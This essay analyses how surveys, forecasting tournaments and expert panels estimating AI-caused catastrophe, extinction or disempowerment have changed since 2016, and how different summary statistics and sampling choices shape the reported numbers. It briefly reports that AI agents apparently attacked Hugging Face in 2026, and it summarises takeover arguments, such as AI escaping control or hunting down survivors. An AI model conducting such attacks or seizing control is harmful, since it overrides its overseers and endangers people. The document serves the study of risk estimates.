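# How group estimates of AI catastrophe have changed since 2020: researcher surveys, forecasting platforms and expert panels

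## What the estimates measure and how a group's number can change

Since 2016, research organisations have repeatedly asked people how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, cause human extinction, or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Respondents include researchers who publish at machine learning conferences, forecasters with good records on other subjects, users of public prediction websites, and people who work on AI safety. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and the Forecasting Research Institute, whose leaders include the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, have each collected such estimates more than once.

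It will be decades before anyone can check most of these estimates. In the meantime, researchers can study whether groups disagree and whether their estimates change as AI improves. Both comparisons depend on details that headlines about surveys tend to omit, starting with what respondents were asked to imagine.

### The outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an *AI catastrophe* as an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. With roughly eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Extinction Tournament*, which discusses an earlier use of the same threshold, calls it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

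*AI extinction* is narrower than AI catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022, it meant that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger put the AI experts' figures for 2100 at 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, a fourfold difference between estimates from the same people in the same tournament.

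AI Impacts uses two other outcomes in its survey of machine learning researchers. Its *disempowerment question* is about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). For its *value question*, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

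| Outcome | Who asks | What counts | Deadline | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people alive die within five years because of AI | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Some 2026 versions assume slow or rapid AI progress |
| AI extinction | Forecasting Research Institute (2022) | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |
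| Disempowerment | AI Impacts | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power | None; 100 years in one version | None |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | AI Impacts | The respondent's own judgement | None | HLMI exists |

One of these outcomes can happen without another. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left everyone alive, a respondent could count that as disempowerment, though no AI catastrophe would have happened. A pathogen built with AI that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not disempowerment if civilisation then recovered. So two groups don't necessarily agree when one gives 5% for disempowerment and the other gives 5% for catastrophe. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, concedes in the *FAQ* on its methods that nobody can tell how much of the respondents' probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence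 that the fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of danger.

Assumptions change the estimates as much as thresholds do. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly by 2030. In Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters estimate how likely an AI failure is to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. Their median was 35% in October 2024. To get the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, one has to multiply that figure by the probability of any global catastrophe. If that were 20%, for example, the result would be 7%. In a companion question, forecasters estimate the probability that an AI catastrophe, if it happens, cuts the human population by 95% or more. Their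 estimate was 45% in December 2024, which has to be multiplied by both the probability of a global catastrophe and the probability that AI causes it to get the overall probability of such a loss.

Studies also define "catastrophic" differently. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, it means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a greater than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. The institute also asks about a much smaller "harm event", with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gives that a 62% chance by 2050.

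Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most work. It concluded that people with similar training who use the same definition and data still reach very different views of both timing and risk.

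### Ten answers, four summaries

Suppose ten people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 60%. (The set is invented, though lopsided in the way real ones are.)

The *median* is the middle of the ordered list, here 5%. The *mean*, the sum divided by ten, is 11.7%, and more than half of it comes from the one person who said 60%. The *tail share* is the percentage of people whose estimate is at or above some level. Four of the ten said 10% or more, so the tail share at that level is 40%. This is easily mistaken for a probability of something happening when the two kinds of percentage appear in neighbouring sentences.

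The *geometric mean of odds* takes more work. One turns each probability $p_i$ into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the tenth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = (o_1 o_2 \cdots o_{10})^{1/10}, \qquad p = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

For the ten answers, $\bar{o}$ is about 0.025 and $p$ is 2.4%. Because the method works on ratios, a move from 0.1% to 1% affects the result about as much as a move from 1% to 9%. That suits small probabilities, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred is large. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the group's estimate zero, so an analyst has to drop or replace such answers first.

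The same ten people therefore "think" 2.4%, 5% or 11.7%. The summaries also respond to different people changing their minds:

| Summary | Original ten | 60% rises to 90% | 0.01% rises to 1% | One 5% rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Mean | 11.7% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Tail share (10% or more) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

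None of the four summaries is the correct one. The median describes a typical respondent and ignores how far the highest and lowest answers are from it. A worried minority can pull the mean up, and very confident sceptics can pull the geometric mean of odds down to a similar degree. The gaps in real data are just as wide. On the main disempowerment question in 2023, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across the three wordings they used that year, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. A writer can therefore make researchers sound either calm or alarmed while quoting the survey accurately.

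### Why a group's number moves

The obvious reason for a group's number to change is that people revised their estimates. But some revisions don't move the median, so a flat median is weak evidence that nobody changed their mind. If the two most worried of the ten people above both lowered their estimates to 10%, the mean would fall from 11.7% to 5.2%, but the median and the tail share would not change.

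A group's estimate can also change because different people answered, which statisticians call a composition effect. In a hypothetical survey, every robotics researcher always answers 5% and every language-model researcher always answers 10%. In the first year, 40 robotics researchers and 60 language-model researchers reply, so the median is 10% and the mean is 8%. In the second year, 60 robotics researchers and 40 language-model researchers reply. The median falls to 5% and the mean to 7%, although nobody has changed their opinion.

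Real surveys run this risk. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts widened its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six. Looking only at authors from the original two venues keeps the type of respondent roughly constant, and where Grace and colleagues checked, those authors answered much like the full sample. Uneven response rates can also skew the mix. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part in 2023, and their median on extinction or disempowerment was higher, so their lower participation would have pulled the group's number down a little.

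Finally, the question may change. The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from the same survey, in which AI Impacts assigned wordings at random. Respondents who estimated the chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Those who estimated the chance that human *inability to control* future AI systems causes it gave a median of 10%, even though this is only one way AI advances could cause it and so should be no more likely. Part of the doubling comes from people's habit of answering in round numbers, which makes medians jump. The means are closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but the mean for the narrower question is still higher.

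The format of the answer may matter far more. The FAQ describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual percentage format. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She knows of only one such result, and she argues that someone who means 0.0001% would type 0% or 1% into a percentage box rather than 5%. Her argument is reasonable for the median, but it does not show which format better reflects what people believe.

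Usually several of these causes act at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a nearly identical version of the disempowerment question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question had an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, respondents picked a band instead of typing a number as the researchers had, and AI had advanced for more than two years. There is no way to tell afterward how much each of these differences contributed to the tenfold gap.

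### Kinds of source

How well anyone can separate the causes of a change depends on how the organisers collect the answers. The AI Impacts survey, which went out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, is a *repeated cross-section*, meaning that a new set of respondents answers nearly identical questions each time. This design controls well for wording but cannot show whether any particular researcher changed their estimate.

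A *panel* surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals' estimates change, and it needs fewer respondents to detect a given shift than surveys that draw a new sample each time. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has been running since mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project covering experts, superforecasters and the public. However, panel members drop out, and the questions may still vary between rounds.

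In a *tournament* such as the XPT, participants forecast, argue in teams and revise their forecasts over several months, with rewards for accuracy and good explanations. The organisers can see whether participants persuade each other, but the record ends with the tournament. On *open platforms* such as Metaculus, anyone may join, forecasts accumulate for years, and the site displays a running figure for whoever has taken part. These platforms provide the most frequent estimates but have the least control over who contributes to them.

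*Superforecasters* appear in both the tournament and the panel. Tetlock and his collaborators identified them through earlier forecasting competitions, where over a year or two they gave unusually accurate answers on matters like foreign elections or the price of gold. That record covers short-range questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and that researchers do not yet know how best to elicit estimates of very unlikely events. "Expert" is a looser label, which can mean anyone with a recent paper at a machine learning conference or a specialist whom organisers picked for their work on AI risk. Switching between these definitions can produce a composition effect.

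### The dates that matter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released the first *reasoning model*, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Incidents involving AI agents followed in mid-2026. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that its own AI agents had likely carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

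The XPT and the 2022 AI Impacts survey both closed before ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in October 2023 and in December 2024, about three months after the release of the first reasoning model. All of LEAP's estimates date from after both releases, and its 2026 catastrophe questions closed on 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

A change in a group's estimate also does not show what caused it. Grace and colleagues list what else happened in the months before their 2023 survey: rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. A researcher who became more worried that year could have been reacting to the technology or to the letters.

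## Surveys of machine learning researchers before ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers that four groups of experts gave in 2012 and 2013. Those experts saw about a one in three chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts used a stricter definition in its 2016 survey, which makes the two surveys hard to compare, so the series starts with the 2016 survey.

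### The 2016 survey and the value question

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers to take a survey in May and June 2016. The researchers had all published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues did not name the survey's topic in the invitation. 352 people (21%) responded, and each answered a random selection of the questions.

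Before the value question, respondents read the definition of HLMI, with instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what is feasible rather than what society would adopt. Then, assuming HLMI whether or not they believed in it, they said how good or bad they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The five outcomes had these labels:

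- extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used the same question. In its online form, each box starts at zero and a running total appears below the last box.

Only the first and last outcomes came with an example, so respondents had to decide for themselves where to put a permanent worldwide dictatorship, for instance. The question also assumes that HLMI will exist at some point. A researcher who answers 5% for "extremely bad" but sees only an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist therefore believes there is a 4% chance that HLMI will lead to that outcome.

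The median answer for "extremely bad" in 2016 was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The medians for the other four outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20% and 10%. The five medians add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and different people may have given them.

On the results page for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organisers call the 5% especially notable because scientists were giving those odds to their own project, but they caution that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". The later "1 in X" experiment by Karger and colleagues gives reason to take that worry seriously.

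### A new definition in 2019

The next survey produced a lower median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome than the 2016 survey, though this may not mean that concern had fallen. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 524 responded. A technical fault had removed questions from some copies, so they sent out a corrected version in March 2020. They also wrote again to the 352 people who had responded in 2016, and 84 replied. Across both groups, 373 people answered the value question, giving "extremely bad" a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7%. One in nine put the full 100% on the two good outcomes.

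However, the newly invited researchers had a different definition, that of "human-level" machine intelligence, which arrives when machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Such machines could still fail at nearly a tenth of those tasks and could cost more than human workers, so someone might reasonably expect less danger from them than from machines that beat people at everything.

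Zhang and colleagues checked whether the definition mattered by turning each person's five answers into one score. They counted an extremely good outcome as 2, a good one as 1, a neutral one as 0, a bad one as −1 and an extremely bad one as −2, and weighted each value by the probability the person gave it:

$$\text{score} = 2p_1 + p_2 - p_4 - 2p_5$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of an extremely good outcome and $p_5$ that of an extremely bad one. A respondent who answers 20%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 5% gets 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6, between "neutral" and "on balance good".

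In 2019, people who read the new definition scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.48 for people who read the old one. The difference is not statistically significant, so Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers. But only people from the 2016 survey received the old definition and only newcomers received the new one, so the comparison could not have separated an effect of the definition from an opposite effect of the type of respondent.

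The repeat respondents are more informative because they were given the same definition both times. Zhang and colleagues matched 68 people who answered the value question in both 2016 and 2019. Their average score was 0.48 in 2016 and fell by less than 0.01. Across all respondents, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.59, and the rise came from newcomers who were given the new definition. Neither change was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that researchers became less worried between 2016 and 2019.

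The answers from these 68 people don't prove that opinion stayed the same, either. With so few people, Zhang and colleagues could have missed an average change of nearly 0.2 in either direction. The score also combines hopes and fears, so a person who moved ten points from "neutral" to "extremely good" and another ten from "neutral" to "extremely bad" would have the same score as before.

### The disempowerment question, added in 2022

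AI Impacts returned to its original definition for its second survey, which ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. The organisers kept the survey as close to the 2016 one as practical, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), a forum copy of Katja Grace's announcement. They contacted about 4,271 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 738 responses, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%.

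On the value question, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, as in 2016, and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave this outcome a probability of at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

To find out what respondents had meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts gave some of them one of two new questions, both versions of the disempowerment question. The median answer was 5% when the stated cause was "future AI advances" and 10% when it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

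So the narrower question drew the higher answer in 2022 and again in 2023. AI Impacts offers two explanations. One is chance, since different random groups answered the two versions and no respondent had to keep their answers consistent across both. The repeat in 2023 makes this less convincing. The other is the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely when it matches their mental picture of how such things happen. Loss of control is a familiar story about AI, and the more general wording may not bring it to mind.

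In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Grace's group takes the new answers as a sign that much of the probability on "extremely bad" refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. This is plausible, but matching medians are weak evidence, especially if many people choose 5% to express any small but serious chance. The new questions also don't assume that HLMI will exist, as the value question does. A sceptic who thinks that machines will never match people at everything can therefore answer 0% to the disempowerment question and still give 10% to "extremely bad" on the value question.

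AI Impacts did not ask about disempowerment in 2016, so its series on that question starts in 2022. Only answers to the value question can be compared across the years before ChatGPT.

### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

Another survey from the same summer produced a much larger figure, 36%, which writers can easily mistake for a probability. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. The team advertised the survey on mailing lists, on Twitter and at a conference, and 480 people completed it. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who had done so.

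Respondents read a series of statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option to make people say which way they leaned. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that it is "plausible" that AI systems could this century, through their decisions, bring about a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

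The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a 36% chance of catastrophe. Respondents gave no probabilities, so the figure also differs from the 48% in the AI Impacts survey, which is the share whose estimates reached a given threshold. Two researchers who both put the chance at 3% might disagree about whether that makes catastrophe plausible. If the people who agreed were mostly those with the highest estimates, the median estimate could be 5% or lower.

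The figure could also overstate or understate how worried NLP researchers were. Some respondents complained that the comparison to all-out nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many people were seriously concerned about harm from AI, which is reasonable if concern includes smaller harms. But people could agree that a disaster on this scale was "plausible" or "could" happen while considering it very unlikely. Other respondents objected to the idea of AI making "decisions", saying that people choose the data, the design and the uses, so they may have disagreed for reasons unrelated to the risk.

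Agreement also varied by group. Among women, 46% agreed, as did 53% of people who described themselves as members of an underrepresented minority in the field. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have become more pessimistic about future technology because existing systems have a record of harming them. A sample with more women would probably have produced a higher total. Michael and colleagues ran this survey only once before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether opinion was changing.

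### What moved between 2016 and 2022

The table below gives the answers to the value question in all three surveys, in per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not publish means for the two good outcomes.

| Outcome | 2016 median | 2016 mean | 2019 median | 2019 mean | 2022 median | 2022 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 27 | 20 | – | 10 | 24 |
| On balance good | 25 | 30 | 27 | – | 20 | 26 |
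| More or less neutral | 20 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was the same in 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose five percentage points, from 9% to 14%. Most of that rise came from the most worried respondents. AI Impacts points out that the share who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad outcome went from 3% to 9%. An extra 6% of respondents at 50% or more would add roughly three of those five points to the mean without necessarily moving the median.

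The rest of the distribution also shifted toward worse outcomes. The average respondent gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 23% in 2016 and 31% in 2022. Applying the scoring method of Zhang and colleagues to the 2022 means gives about 0.3, compared with 0.52 in 2016. The average researcher still expected more good than harm, but by a smaller margin.

Answers to other repeated questions moved in the same direction. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and in 2022 69% did. Both surveys also presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine pursuing a badly specified goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. The share who called this one of the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 21%. Respondents didn't have to estimate the probability of an unlikely event to answer either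 question, so these shifts are hard to attribute to difficulty with small probabilities.

The rise in concern could partly reflect a change in who answered. AI Impacts kept the same wording and the same two conferences, but the conferences had grown enormously. Even though AI Impacts wrote to only part of the 2021 author list, it contacted more than two and a half times as many people as in 2016, so at least six in ten of them can't have been on the earlier list. Concern could have risen without anyone changing their mind, for instance if younger researchers arrived more worried than older ones. AI Impacts also wrote again to people who had taken part in 2016 or 2019, to compare their answers over time, but it does not report those answers separately on its results page. The results are best read as showing that authors at these conferences, as a group, had become more worried by the summer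 of 2022. How much of that came from individuals changing their minds is unknown.

The increase probably came after 2019, in the years when large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022) appeared. The mean for "extremely bad" was no higher in 2019 than in 2016, and the 68 repeat respondents had hardly changed their answers. This timing is uncertain because the 2019 survey used a different definition, and none of the surveys asked people why their views had changed.

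The increase came before ChatGPT, so 2022 is a better baseline than 2016 for measuring how estimates changed after the chatbot's release. Although researchers answered the 2022 survey before the release, the public mostly encountered the results afterward. AI Impacts lists ten notable places that cited them, including *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Vox*, and nine of the ten citations date from 2023.

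## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, June to October 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in June 2022, the month AI Impacts opened its second researcher survey. The institute asked a much smaller group similar questions and had them debate their answers. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. Forecasting closed on 31 October, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute asked about the same kind of catastrophe again in 2026, so the XPT is the natural starting point for judging whether experts and superforecasters have converged.

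### How the tournament worked

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic and soon after the philosopher Toby Ord published his personal estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group such questions.

An ordinary forecasting tournament would not have worked, because it rewards accuracy after the events have happened, and nobody could wait until 2100 to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022) that tournaments suit this subject badly, since feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

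The organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but expected most superforecasters to say 2% could record both numbers honestly without losing money. But participants also lost little by being careless with their own forecasts. The organisers also rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, and paid bonuses for written explanations that persuaded other people.

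The forecasting had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of the other teams and had a last chance to change its own.

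Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much it would cost to train the largest AI models. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions so that participants would be forecasting the same events.

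### The estimates

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

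(Her introduction swaps the sizes of the two groups, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That can't be right, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.)

The AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', while for a catastrophe by 2100 it was less than six times theirs. In percentage points, however, the gap was wider for 2100, at almost ten points compared with a third of a point for 2030. Comparisons of estimates made in different years also depend on the measure used. If both groups doubled their estimates, the ratio would stay the same but the gap in percentage points would double, so a writer could describe the disagreement as either stable or growing.

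AI accounted for much of the participants' concern about the century. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, respectively.

Despite the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to other risks, which would explain how people whose probability estimates differ tenfold could agree on where extra money should go.

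### AI compared with nuclear war

The median superforecaster considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A likely reason, offered by Astral Codex Ten, is that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the first explosions of a nuclear war, but an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

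The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That comparison is in percentage points. In proportional terms, their disagreements over extinction by 2100 were almost the same size for both risks. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median of 0.55% was a little over seven times the superforecasters'. The nuclear experts' median is uncertain because the group had only about a dozen members. Still, the AI gap looks exceptional mainly because both experts and superforecasters thought AI extinction more likely than nuclear extinction, which leaves more room for a difference in percentage points.

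Karger thinks the results count against one explanation for both gaps, that people who study a danger for a living overestimate all small probabilities. The two groups gave virtually the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, where scientists have a long geological record to draw on.

The participants' general outlook did matter, though. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement about AI was about how fragile civilisation is. A person's view on that has a large effect on forecasts of events that have never happened, but little effect on forecasts about asteroids, which can be based on known frequencies.

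### What they argued about

Much of the discussion was about how far AI would progress. Sceptics doubted that *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data, would continue to hold. They expected regulation and ordinary caution to keep AI away from critical systems. Many also thought it would be extraordinarily hard to kill almost everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find them.

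Participants who were more worried answered that AI had already progressed faster than predicted and that AI systems might improve themselves until they found a way to cause a catastrophe. They expected people to hand critical systems over to AI because automation would be much more efficient. Some pointed out that an attack would only have to succeed once.

The sceptics' argument about remote populations is a reason to doubt extinction. It is a weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and no reason to doubt a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. AI Impacts asked about that last outcome, but the XPT did not include it. A superforecaster could therefore give 0.38% for extinction and a much higher figure on the disempowerment question without contradiction.

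Different expectations about the pace of technical progress explain only part of the disagreement, because both groups expected advanced AI this century, with median dates of 2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters. They differed far more about its effects on the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger regards this difference as a key to the dispute over risk. Someone can expect machines to become very capable and still expect institutions to absorb them slowly, as they did earlier inventions.

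Each side also doubted the other's judgement. Sceptics wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had long predicted too much too soon, and that their forecasts should be given less weight. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of his peers. He said many superforecasters saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He was also unimpressed by the experts and met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small fraction of the participants. Karger, who does not take sides, told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters may have known too little about AI, or the experts may have been biased towards seeing danger.

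### Why so few people changed their minds

The two groups ended the tournament about as far apart as the table shows. The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others. It cannot tell whether the groups converged on the shorter-term questions, because too few people answered those both early and late in the tournament. Karger calls this a design flaw.

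Several participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions (59) and should have given most of the time to a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant doubted that written threads could carry such complex arguments and had wanted to set up calls. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the details by then, and felt no connection to a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Elsewhere, participants complained of careless answers, including a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050.

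These complaints make it plausible that participants did not read some good arguments. That explains less well why the most active participants, who presumably read the most, did not change their forecasts much either.

The organisers have since proposed a psychological explanation. Participants knew they would never be confronted with an embarrassing mistake on long-range questions, so they may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. In support, the organisers note that participants who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But this evidence covers only the worried participants, and sceptics were just as free from feedback. Someone with an unusually high estimate also has to guess further from their own view to get the group's view right.

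### Whether the better predictors were less worried

Within both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group:

| Outcome by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
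| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. There is some evidence of this link for short-range questions, but none yet for questions about 2100.

Hadshar also cautions that superforecasters earned higher scores than experts only because they were better at predicting superforecasters' answers, and that the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may simply know what their friends think. The AI experts' drop from 12% to 3% is based on five people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so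 the questions with known answers have not settled the matter either.

### Who the experts were

The XPT's experts were a different group from the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed. The XPT's organisers contacted research laboratories, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. They received hundreds of expressions of interest, which two analysts screened by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. They chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

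People who answer an advertisement for a tournament about human extinction probably already think the subject is important. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited money and time, and many of them rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

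These percentages cover all 80 experts, so they do not show how many of the AI experts came from the movement. They do suggest that the 12% median for catastrophe is too high to represent AI researchers in general. The organisers acknowledge that the sample drew heavily on the effective altruism community and that the people who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields. Some writers quote the results without this warning.

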